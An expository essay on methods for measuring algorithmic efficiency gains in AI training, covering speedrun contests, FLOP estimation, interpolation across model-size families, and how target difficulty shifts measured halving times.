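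Other ideas seem to depend on the scale of the contest. The speedrun's organizers doubt that one of them, a cap on how confident the model's predictions can be, will scale. Settings such as a learning rate tuned to one model size may also fail at another. The lookup table is probably in this group, because a larger model trained on far more text would learn many of the repeated phrases by itself. nanochat's rules address this problem by requiring each entry to work for models with several different numbers of layers.

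Contests can also miss progress. METR cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. An idea that helps only above a billion parameters would not set a record in a contest run at 124 million.

### From seconds to FLOP

Wall-clock time depends on the chips, on how well the software uses them and on how many operations the training needs. Only a reduction in operations lowers the compute. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* similarly separates algorithmic speedups, which change what the training program calculates, from gains in hardware and implementation. The speedrun's baseline took 90 minutes on eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips and 45 minutes on eight H100s, so the newer hardware alone halved the time.

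Even when the hardware is fixed, as in the speedrun, the time to reach the target depends on the software. One record in 2026 saved 0.3 seconds by replacing part of the attention calculation with an equivalent, faster formula. Inefficient software can also make a good algorithm slow. Developers of RWKV-7, an alternative to the Transformer, trained a model of the speedrun's size to a loss of about 3.27 in 5,100 steps, the same number as a Transformer record from October 2024. But their program was so inefficient that they asked for help speeding it up, and it would have ranked far behind on time.

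The most reliable conversion counts operations with the formula for training compute, rather than starting from training time. For a language model, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the formula's factor of 3 raises this to six. The baseline had 124 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The February 2025 record used a model of about the same size and 0.73 billion tokens, or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Compute fell 14-fold while time fell 15-fold, so the halving time is nearly the same by either measure. This count leaves out some of the work in the attention layers, which the newer recipes also reduced.

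When token counts aren't available, the clock gives an estimate:

FLOP ≈ seconds × number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a program achieves. One nanochat run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds on eight H100s. Each chip's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so the run's utilization was 50%. The speedrun's baseline had a utilization of only about 35%, so using nanochat's 50% to estimate its compute would give a result more than 40% too high.

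The peak also depends on numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and several recent records use 8-bit. Two runs of equal length and utilization can therefore differ twofold in FLOP.

The formula also gives an upper limit on compute, because utilization can't exceed 100%. In 6.7 seconds, eight H100s can do at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations with 8-bit numbers, 70 times fewer than the baseline used. The FLOP halving time between May 2024 and October 2026 is therefore at most 4.7 months. This counts only the graphics chips, but the table that made the record possible came from the other processors.

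Estimates of software's contribution are fairly small. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* had AI models estimate the FLOP of each record and found that everything other than reductions in operations accounted for about a 1.1-fold gain between 2024 and 2026. That may be low for the later records. In Brunborg's list, the changes that sound like pure execution speed, such as new library versions and faster low-level code, account for roughly a 1.25-fold gain between February 2025 and the record of 67.6 seconds, out of a total gain of 2.7-fold.

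Fixed overheads take up a larger share of the time as runs get shorter. In early 2025, the organizers began timing ten steps that they had previously left untimed, which added 0.85 seconds. That was 0.5% of the record then, and it would be 13% of a 6.7-second run.

Over longer periods, cheaper hardware accounts for the largest part of the fall in training cost. The same analysis estimates that training the largest GPT-2 cost up to $50,000 in 2019, while Karpathy's reproduction cost $672 in 2024. It attributes about tenfold of the difference to cheaper hardware and threefold to using fewer FLOP, which leaves about 2.5-fold for better use of the chips and other gains. Over those five years, the cost halved about every 10 months and the FLOP required halved about every 38 months. The underlying estimates could be off by a factor of four, so the FLOP figure is very rough.

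These figures exclude the compute entrants spend searching for a better recipe. The Yale team, for example, ran dozens of failed experiments before its 0.6-second gain, according to *modded nanoGPT WR*.

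## Interpolating along a family of model sizes

Developers often release a model in several sizes, all trained with the same recipe. Each size is a finished run, so its final score is a point on the recipe's scaling curve. If the target score falls between two of these points, interpolating between them gives the approximate compute of a size that would have finished at the target. This is a B figure. The compute at which a long run crosses the target is higher, because the run's learning-rate schedule is unfinished at that point and its network is oversized for the target. Interpolation avoids both problems, and it needs no new training if the developer has published the scores and the compute.

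The method has four steps:

1. Collect the final score and training compute of every member of the family, using the same scoring procedure as for the baseline.
2. Plot the scores against the logarithm of compute.
3. Find the two members that finished just below and just above the target.
4. Draw a straight line between them and read off the compute where it crosses the target.

As a formula, with F₁ and S₁ for the compute and score of the smaller model, F₂ and S₂ for the larger one, and S* for the target, the crossing compute F* is

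log F* = log F₁ + (log F₂ − log F₁) × (S* − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁)

Suppose the smaller model scores 50% after 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the larger one 70% after 1.6 × 10²². A target of 65% is three quarters of the way from 50% to 70%. The larger model used eight times as much compute, which is three doublings. Three quarters of that is 2.25 doublings, which puts the crossing at about 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The larger model's overshoot factor is then about 1.7.

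### Choosing the scales

Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. A straight line between two models of very different sizes therefore lies above the true curve and overestimates the compute needed to reach the target. The error is much larger when the horizontal axis is raw compute.

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, had to deal with this when they measured a small improvement in how language models encode the position of each token. They trained five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with the old method and the new one, and asked how much more compute the old method needed to match the new one's loss. At 217 million parameters, the new method lowered the loss by 0.0057. The old method's next size up, with 608 million parameters, used 9.5 times as much compute and had a loss 0.273 lower. Their published figures give these answers for the 217-million-parameter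 model:

| How to connect the old method's results | Extra compute the old method needs |
|---|---|
| Straight line, loss against raw compute | 17.8% |
| Straight line, loss against log compute | 4.8% |
| Straight line, log loss against log compute | 4.6% |
| Slope of a power law fitted to all five sizes | 4.5% |

Karypis and colleagues chose the logarithm of compute for this reason. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), which compares optimizers in the same way, takes the logarithm of the loss as well.

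Accuracy has a ceiling of 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, a floor set by guessing, so scores tend to rise in an S shape as compute grows, slowly near both ends and fastest in the middle. The logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p, stretches the ends and straightens an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100%. Suppose one member of a family scores 60% with 10²¹ FLOP and the next scores 95% with 10²². For a target of 90%, interpolating the raw scores gives 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, while interpolating the logits gives 5.1 × 10²¹.

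Existing benchmark data don't settle which scale is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted both an S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% to 1,324 benchmark scores. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%. A study can report the crossing on both scales. If the two answers differ a lot, the two model sizes are too far apart or the target is too close to the ceiling.

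Loss has no ceiling of this kind and is usually less noisy than a benchmark score. But comparing losses requires every model to predict the same held-out text, and a family trained on different data may do better or worse on that text for reasons unrelated to its general ability.

Changing the distances between models' scores can change a measured trend even if the models' ranking stays the same. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, using benchmark scores to estimate quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Removing benchmarks flagged for contamination, where test questions may have leaked into training data, barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year because the distances between models had changed. Interpolation also depends on those distances,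 so a stable ranking is no evidence that the estimated compute needed to reach a target score is accurate.

### Targets outside the family's range

If even the smallest model in the family finishes above the target, its total compute is an upper limit on the compute needed to reach the target. Extending the line below the smallest model gives a risky estimate of that compute.

We can test extrapolation on the figures from Karypis and colleagues. Suppose they had not trained the 52-million-parameter model with the old method, and we wanted to estimate the compute needed to reach its loss. Extending a line through the next two sizes, with loss plotted against log compute, gives 1/64 of the compute used by the 217-million-parameter model. The actual figure is 1/34, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.9. Plotting the logarithm of the loss instead gives 1/39, which is much closer.

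When a loss curve flattens, extending a straight line past the measured sizes underestimates the compute needed to reach a given loss, because the curve lies above the line. Extending a new family to smaller sizes to match an old target therefore makes progress look too fast. Extending an old family to larger sizes to match a newer, better model makes progress look too slow. Karypis and colleagues had to do this at their largest size, and they call the result conservative.

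Fitting a curve to the whole family doesn't remove the risk. The power law has three adjustable constants, one of which is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. With that constant set anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0, the curve can still fit the five sizes to within 0.006, about as closely as repeated runs agree with each other. These curves nearly coincide within the family's range but diverge outside it.

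Another way to cover a wide range is to link several families. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research, explains that a measure based on only one reference can't distinguish weak models below the reference's range. For models above that range, it shows how quickly they reached the reference's best score, not how far they surpassed it. *TasteVal* therefore compares each model with a reference near its own level and uses models measured against two references to link the references. If one model is 6 times as efficient as the older reference and twice as efficient as the newer one, the newer reference is 3 times as efficient as the older.

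An efficiency study can link model families from successive years in the same way, but errors multiply along the chain, and a link measured at one scale may not hold at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured gains depend strongly on which algorithm is the reference, because some algorithms help more at larger scale.

### Families whose members are not peers

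Interpolation assumes that each model in the family is about as good as its recipe allows for its compute. The best peak learning rate for Karypis and colleagues' models fell 11-fold between 52 million and 608 million parameters, so a family trained at one fixed rate would include some badly tuned models that violate this assumption.

Many developers train every size on the same amount of text, partly because extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. Meta trained all four sizes of LLaMA 2, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens. That is about 29 tokens per parameter for the largest model, fairly close to the compute-efficient ratio of about 20, but 286 for the smallest.

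By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the 7-billion-parameter model used roughly 1.9 times as much compute as a model with 20 tokens per parameter would need for the same loss, while the 70-billion-parameter model used almost no extra. If the family reaches the target score near its small end, the compute estimate would therefore be up to about twice as high as it should be. The family also makes each doubling of compute look more useful than it is, because its largest model used 10 times as much compute as its smallest, while a family with 20 tokens per parameter at every size would need about 18 times as much for the same improvement.

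Distillation, which trains a small model partly on the outputs of a larger one, has the opposite effect. The small model benefits from compute that went into its teacher, but its total doesn't include that compute. If the target is near the small model's score, the estimated compute to reach it is too low. The small model is also too high on the plot, which flattens the line and makes extra compute look less useful.

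These problems can be hard to detect because developers don't always disclose distillation or the use of text written by other models. If the family has three or more models, a study can at least drop the smallest one and check whether the estimate changes.

### Using one slope for every model

Most models don't belong to a family with published compute for each size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by measuring the slope inside a few families and applying it to all models. It first combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. Capability C then depends on training compute F:

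C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Two models with the same recipe share k and b, so if one finishes *d* units above the target, the formula gives

overshoot factor = exp(*d* / k)

GPT-4o finished 0.17 units above GPT-4. At the average slope of 0.168, its overshoot factor for GPT-4's level would be about 2.8, so a version built to finish at that level would have needed 36% of GPT-4o's compute.

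To estimate yearly progress, the study subtracts k log F from each model's capability to get b, then measures how fast b rises among models that were the most capable at release. With the average slope, k = 0.168, b rises by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or roughly six, each year.

The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

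| Family | k | Compute equivalent of 0.1 units of overshoot | Yearly reduction in compute (95% interval) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 1.7× | 5× (2–10×) | 5.2 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 1.6× | 4× (1–10×) | 6.0 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.3× | 20× (7–50×) | 2.8 months |
| Average | 0.168 | 1.8× | 6× (1–50× across the families) | 4.6 months |

A smaller k increases the yearly reduction in two ways. Compute accounts for less of each model's capability, so b is larger, and each unit of b corresponds to more compute. This is why switching from the LLaMA 2 slope to the LLaMA 3.1 slope, which is 40% lower, makes the yearly reduction five times as large.

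Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it. Distillation of the smaller models would explain the low slope, but as far as they know, those models were not distilled. Fixed token counts don't explain the low slope either. Correcting LLaMA 2 for its token counts, as above, would lower its k from 0.20 to about 0.16, but the same correction would also lower LLaMA 3.1's k, because Meta trained every size of that family on about the same amount of text too.

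Fitting the slope to all models with known compute instead gives k = 0.22 and a reduction of only 2.7-fold per year. This slope is probably too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope includes some of the gain from better recipes. Measuring within a family avoids this by holding the recipe fixed, but each family has only four models.

The capability scale adds its own error. When the study fitted capabilities separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and to benchmarks they don't, the first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but at the average slope it corresponds to a factor of two in compute. The formula also assumes that k is constant, so it can't represent gains that grow with scale. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change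 them by nearly a factor of ten.

### Treating nearby scores as equal

The same study also ran a direct check that needs no slope. It sorted models into ranges 0.3 capability units wide, took the first model in each range, and looked for later models there that used less compute than any before them. If at least three models set such records, it fitted a trend to their compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

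Much of that spread may come from the width of the ranges. At k = 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of exp(0.3 / 0.168), or about six, in compute. A model at the bottom of a range can therefore use a sixth of the compute of one at the top with no improvement in the recipe. The check would show this as a sixfold yearly gain if the two models came out a year apart, and as a gain of 6³, or about 216-fold, if they came out four months apart. The check also selects models that used little compute, which tend to be near the bottom of each range, so the error probably makes progress look too fast.

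Moving the range slightly changes the answer enormously:

| Capability range | Yearly reduction in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2–1.5 | 400× | 1.4 months |
| 1.3–1.6 | 300× | 1.5 months |
| 1.4–1.7 | 10× | 3.6 months |
| 1.7–2.0 | 40× | 2.3 months |
| 2.0–2.3 | 2× | 12 months |

The ranges 1.3–1.6 and 1.4–1.7 overlap by two thirds, but their results differ 30-fold. The study describes this check as less reliable than its main method.

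The two methods can also be combined. A study can choose one target inside the range and divide each model's compute by exp(*d* / k), where *d* is the model's score minus the target. The slope is then used only over a small distance, so an error in k matters less. Over 0.05 units the effect is small, but over 0.3 units the choice between the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 slopes changes the correction from 4.5-fold to 12-fold.

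Studies of the price of running models also have to decide what counts as reaching a score. An earlier price study by Epoch AI accepted a range of scores for each milestone. For GPT-3's level on MMLU, the range was 43.9% to 100%, so a model far above the milestone counted at its full price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) looked for the cheapest way to hit a given score at each date and found that the price fell 13-fold per year. This limits the effect of overshoot, because a model above the score sets the price only if no weaker qualifying model costs less. The estimated price is still too high when a cheaper, weaker model is missing from the market.

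### Families trained for the comparison

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training the families themselves, as Patel and Han did to compare data and model improvements. They used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, each about three times the last. At each budget they tried several combinations of model size and training length and kept the one with the lowest held-out loss, so every point on their curves has a sensible balance of parameters and tokens. They ran each point with at least three seeds.

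They could not use loss as the target, because the training data differed from one family to the next. Instead they scored every model on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They took the score of the 2019 recipe or dataset at a given budget as the target and found the lowest compute at which a newer curve reached it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Halving time |
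|---|---|---|
| Data, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12.0× | 20 months |
| Model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 | 3.7× | 39 months |
| Both together, measured directly | about 15× | 18 months |

The last row follows from their joint estimate of 1.57-fold per year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold and a halving time of 13 months, which is faster than the joint estimate implies, so the gains overlap. A study that measures each improvement alone and multiplies the results can overstate total progress even if every crossing is right.

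These halving times are much longer than the 4.6 months from the Rosetta Stone study. Patel and Han say theirs may be too long for several reasons, including that some improvements only help larger models and that a different benchmark would have favored different data. Their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is tiny by current standards. Their comparison also covers only pretraining with public recipes and datasets, while the Rosetta Stone study covers finished commercial models.

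Noise affects the individual gains too. The crossing is the lowest compute at which a curve reaches the target, so a lucky score can put it too early, as with first touch on a training curve. GPT-NeoX, one of the intermediate recipes, beat GPT-2 at the smaller budgets but scored below it at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark, since GPT-NeoX had the better loss on one of the datasets. They had to extrapolate to get GPT-NeoX's gain, as they did for the Pile, a public dataset that did worse than the older OpenWebText.

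Even a very small family of models can be informative. To make the smaller ResNet-50 that matched AlexNet with 2.1 times less compute, Hernandez and Brown cut the depth by a factor of 1.4, the width by 1.2 and the image resolution by 1.3. These changes should reduce the compute per image about 3.4-fold, because it grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution. The smaller network therefore needed about 13 epochs instead of 8, but each epoch took much less compute.

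Shrinking the network would raise its gain over AlexNet from 2.2-fold to about 4.7-fold. That is slightly ahead of GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold, so the smaller version would have set a record in 2015. The 44-fold total would not change. Hernandez and Brown also tried larger and smaller versions of EfficientNet-b0 and ShuffleNet v2 and found that the original sizes were already close to right for the target.

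The experiment combines two methods, since it changes the network's size but still uses a training curve to find the point where the network reaches the target. It also tests only one smaller version, which isn't enough to locate the minimum compute. An even smaller ResNet, or one with a learning-rate schedule built to end at the target, might have reached it with less compute.

### Families from different developers

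Comparing families from different developers mixes changes over time with differences in skill, data and purpose. According to an estimate in a 2026 forum comment, DeepMind's Gopher (2021) reached the same HellaSwag scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia (both 2023) with roughly a tenth of the compute. Treating Cerebras-GPT as Gopher's successor would suggest that the compute needed for a fixed score rose tenfold in about two years.

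The families' original papers support part of the comment's description. Cerebras-GPT has seven sizes, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher has six, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Only the largest Gopher model, trained on about one token per parameter, fits the comment's claim that the family followed an older rule favoring large models trained on relatively little text. The 1.4-billion-parameter version trained on 214 tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-efficient amount.

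Gopher's sizes also leave a large gap. At six operations per parameter per token, the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the next size up, 280 billion, used about 5 × 10²³, or 39 times as much. The largest Cerebras-GPT used about 2 × 10²². If Gopher really was 10 times as efficient, it would have matched that model at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is well below the gap and close to what its own 1.4-billion-parameter version used. That version used about 1.6 times as much compute as a balanced model would need, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula, so the fixed token count can't explain Gopher's advantage. Correcting for it would make the advantage slightly larger.

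Better data and better tuning are both plausible explanations. A reply to the comment points out that Gopher's training set contained about 2.1 terabytes of books, around 20 times the amount in the Pile, which the other two families used. The comparison can't separate their effects, because the developers changed the data, architecture and settings together.

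## How the height of the target changes the measured rate

Two studies can measure exactly how much compute each model needs to first reach the target and still report different rates, because one sets a modest target score and the other a demanding one. An old recipe's score levels off as its compute grows. The recipe needs little compute to reach a target far below its ceiling and a vast amount to reach one just below it, and no amount will take it past the ceiling.

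Flattening alone doesn't produce the disagreement. If a new recipe matched the old one at every score with a quarter of the compute, its scaling curve would be the old curve moved two doublings to the left, and the gain would be fourfold at every target. The target's height matters when the two curves have different shapes. In this invented example, the old recipe scores 80 − 30/√C after C units of compute, and a recipe from two years later scores 90 − 30/√C:

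| Target | Compute with the old recipe | Compute with the new recipe | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25× | 21 months |
| 70 | 9 | 2.25 | 4× | 12 months |
| 75 | 36 | 4 | 9× | 7.6 months |
| 79 | 900 | 7.4 | 121× | 3.5 months |
| 85 | never reaches it | 36 | none | none |

Erdil and Besiroglu objected in 2022 that the results of fixed-target studies depend on how hard the target is. If the target is easy, early models can readily reach it as compute budgets grow, which makes better algorithms look less important. If the target is hard, early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute, so algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

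At a low enough target, a newer recipe can even do worse than an older one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who updated a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern techniques cut its error rate by more than half with no extra compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer, an image model of a much newer type, performed poorly on the same budget.

### The ImageNet regression

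Erdil and Besiroglu's regression predicts an image model's top-1 accuracy from its compute, its number of training images and its year:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images / 1.28 million)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises in an S-curve from 0 to 1. More compute pushes σ(C) toward 1, but accuracy can't exceed σ(D). For networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, that ceiling was 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022.

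The paper gives a halving time for each of five targets. The two compute columns below are calculated from its coefficients, again for ImageNet alone, and reproduce the first four halving times to within about 0.1 months.

| Target accuracy | Compute with a 2012 recipe (AlexNet = 1) | Compute with a 2022 recipe (AlexNet = 1) | Published halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.000015 | 7.7 months |
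| 70% | 53 | 0.00075 | 7.5 months |
| 80% | about 100,000 | 0.4 | 6.7 months |
| 84% | over 400 million | 56 | 5.4 months |
| 88% | never reaches it | never reaches it | 0.67 months |

The last halving time is about 20 days, which isn't a believable rate of progress. An 88% target is above the ceilings for both years, so the rounded coefficients give no crossing. Close to a ceiling, a tiny change in a coefficient determines whether a crossing exists.

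All the variation between the rows comes from the 0.019 coefficient in the formula for D, which raises the ceiling a little each year. If it were zero, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every target. Its interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, and a negative value would make measured progress slower at hard targets. The regression is therefore weak evidence for the pattern in the table, though the argument about ceilings doesn't depend on it.

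The paper's overall estimate of about nine months is longer than any in the table, partly because it includes only better use of compute, not the rising ceiling. It is also an average of skewed estimates from resampled versions of the dataset, with a 95% interval from under 4 months to over 25.

### Why two different targets gave the same rate

Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet's score and 17 months at ResNet-50's much higher score. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AlexNet's low score is one reason why 16 months is longer than their estimate of nine. But at 60%, roughly where the regression places AlexNet, their table gives 7.7 months, only a month longer than at 80%. The target's height therefore can't explain much of the difference.

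The two methods' results differ far more than the results for any two ordinary targets. Over seven years, a halving time of 7.7 months would reduce compute about 1,900-fold, while Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold reduction. Planned runs might raise the measured gain several-fold, but probably not the roughly 40-fold needed to close the gap.

The regression is likely wrong here because it extrapolates. It uses at most three of the top models from each paper, so it has few examples of modern recipes trained with very little compute. Its coefficients imply that a 2022 recipe would reach 60% accuracy with about 7 × 10¹² FLOP. That is enough for one pass through ImageNet at 5.5 million FLOP per image, about 1/200 of what EfficientNet-b0 uses. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against relying on predictions far from the range of their data.

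The 16- and 17-month figures are close partly because each target has its own starting date. Hernandez and Brown measure from 2012 for AlexNet's score and from 2015 for ResNet-50's, so each original recipe only has to reach the score it got. AlexNet's recipe might never match ResNet-50's score, however much compute it used. Both series also end with networks from the same 2019 family, EfficientNet-b0 and EfficientNet-b1.

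Some of the agreement is probably luck. OpenAI's figure for ResNet-50's score, a tenfold gain in four years, gives a halving time of 14 months, while a consistent operation count gives an eightfold gain and a halving time of 16 months. The overshoot problem also differs between the targets. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's score at epoch 4, while EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 epochs to match ResNet-50, so an unfinished learning-rate schedule probably inflated the compute measured at AlexNet's score more. If a run planned to end at AlexNet's score had cut EfficientNet-b0's compute threefold, as planning seems to do for ResNet-18, the halving time at that score would be about 12 months, and the easier target would show faster progress.

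### Language models and the move to Transformers

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar regression to text, using more than 200 evaluations on the WikiText and Penn Treebank benchmarks from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, but the published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval, so the change suggests that the first one was far too narrow.

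Small differences in halving time compound over 11 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts Ho and colleagues' total gain at about 22,000-fold, which is a halving time of about 9 months. At exactly 8 months, the total would be over 90,000-fold.

Estimates like this usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested that assumption with two sets of experiments. The first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its optimizer or its way of encoding each token's position, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed validation loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for text before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted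 a 21.7-fold gain.

In the second set, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, all under 30 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate for each size and fitted a curve to the lowest losses at each level of compute. The fit sets the part of the loss that no model can remove at 1.9. At an adjusted loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At the harder target of 2.5, the LSTM needed 29 times as much, and at the compute budgets typical of 2017 it needed about 77 times as much.

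If the two recipes were six years apart, those gaps would be halving times of 24, 15 and 11.5 months. No ceiling is involved here, because the two curves simply have different slopes. When the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent b₁ for the old recipe and b₂ for the new one, the gain grows with the new recipe's compute:

gain ∝ compute^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

With exponents of 0.15 and 0.20, for example, a run with 1,000 times more compute shows a gain 10 times as large.

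A Transformer with the older components, by contrast, had almost the same slope as a modern one. So the improvements since 2017 that the researchers tested seem to give the same gain at any scale, at least for models this small.

The study then extrapolated to the 2023 level of compute on the trend among notable models and added estimates for two changes it didn't test. One was mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The other was the move from a 2020 rule that favored large models trained on relatively little text to the balance recommended by the Chinchilla study. The total gain came to 3,360-fold, including 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and 3.7-fold from the better balance. Counted in halvings of the compute needed, those are about 72% and 16% of the total.

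At small budgets, the experiments and estimates from other studies together give a gain of less than 100-fold from 2012 to 2023. That is a halving time of 20 months or more, more than twice the 9 months implied by a 22,000-fold gain.

If most of the gain appears only at scale, a regression attributes to time some improvement that comes from growing compute budgets, which increased about 4.1-fold a year for notable models. The study also cites an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could cut Ho and colleagues' total by a factor of about ten, which would lengthen the halving time to about 12 months.

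The choice of the old recipe matters as much as the height of the target. Progress measured against an LSTM continues for as long as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything new, while progress measured against an early Transformer can be almost zero over the same period. The 3,360-fold figure also depends on extending an LSTM's curve far beyond any LSTM in the experiments. The experiments used a single-layer LSTM, which did better than two layers at the smallest and largest sizes tested, but did not include later variants that might have scaled better.

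Patel and Han suggest that filtered data matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare, while large models can still learn from poorer text. They suggest that better model recipes, by contrast, matter most for large models. Much of the research on recipes kept large runs from failing, for example by stopping the training signals from growing out of control, and a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of the benefit of making a much larger run possible. A harder target might therefore raise the measured gain from better recipes and lower the gain from better data.

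### Scaling the old recipe up or the new one down

Davidson describes two ways for a company to measure a year's progress when gains depend on scale. In a hypothetical example, the company trained its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵.

In the first calculation, the target is the 2026 model's score. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, about a 3.3-fold gain. In the second, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the smaller model's score as the target. The 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a 2.5-fold gain.

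Most published studies use a lower target than either of these, the old model's own score. Davidson's numbers can be extended to that case by assuming that the gain grows as a power of compute. With the recipes a year apart:

| Target | Compute with the 2026 recipe | Compute with the 2025 recipe | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the full 2026 model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3× | 6.9 months |
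| Score of the 2026 recipe on the 2025 budget | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5× | 9.1 months |
| Score of the 2025 model (extension of Davidson's numbers) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2.1× | 11.5 months |

The first calculation shows how much compute the year's research saved at the scale where the company now trains. That is the right figure for comparing the largest models of different years while budgets keep growing. The second shows how much research alone improved the results from a fixed budget. The third shows how little compute someone now needs to reproduce last year's model.

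Davidson needs the second answer to judge whether AI systems could improve AI software so quickly that progress speeds up without additional hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. In many models, the outcome depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The first calculation overstates *r*, because compute would stay nearly constant during such an explosion.

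Davidson considers the bias small, since companies probably measure progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The bias would be much larger over a long interval. In another invented example, mixture-of-experts cuts the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵, so a company that adopts it early and measures its benefit after years of growth credits research with gains that came from using more compute.

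Even in the one-year example, the second calculation lowers both the logarithm of the gain and *r* by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. The bias is therefore small only if *r* isn't close to 1.

The second calculation is also easier to check because it extends the old recipe's curve to only 2.5 times the compute of the largest run the curve is based on, compared with 10 times in the first. It requires an extra training run as large as the 2025 model's, though a company that tests its new recipe at several scales may already have one.

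### Turning a fall in loss into a compute ratio

The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 look suitable for the first calculation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes them as a metric for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. The loss, called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. The correct token therefore typically got a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

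Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses and found a drop of about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and 0.156 per year afterwards. These are changes in loss per year, not gains in compute efficiency. Raschka wishes for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but even that would be only part of what a conversion needs. The other part is the old recipe's scaling curve, which shows how much the loss would have fallen from extra compute alone. Near a given loss, the conversion is

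doublings saved by the new recipe = fall in loss / fall per doubling of compute − doublings of training compute

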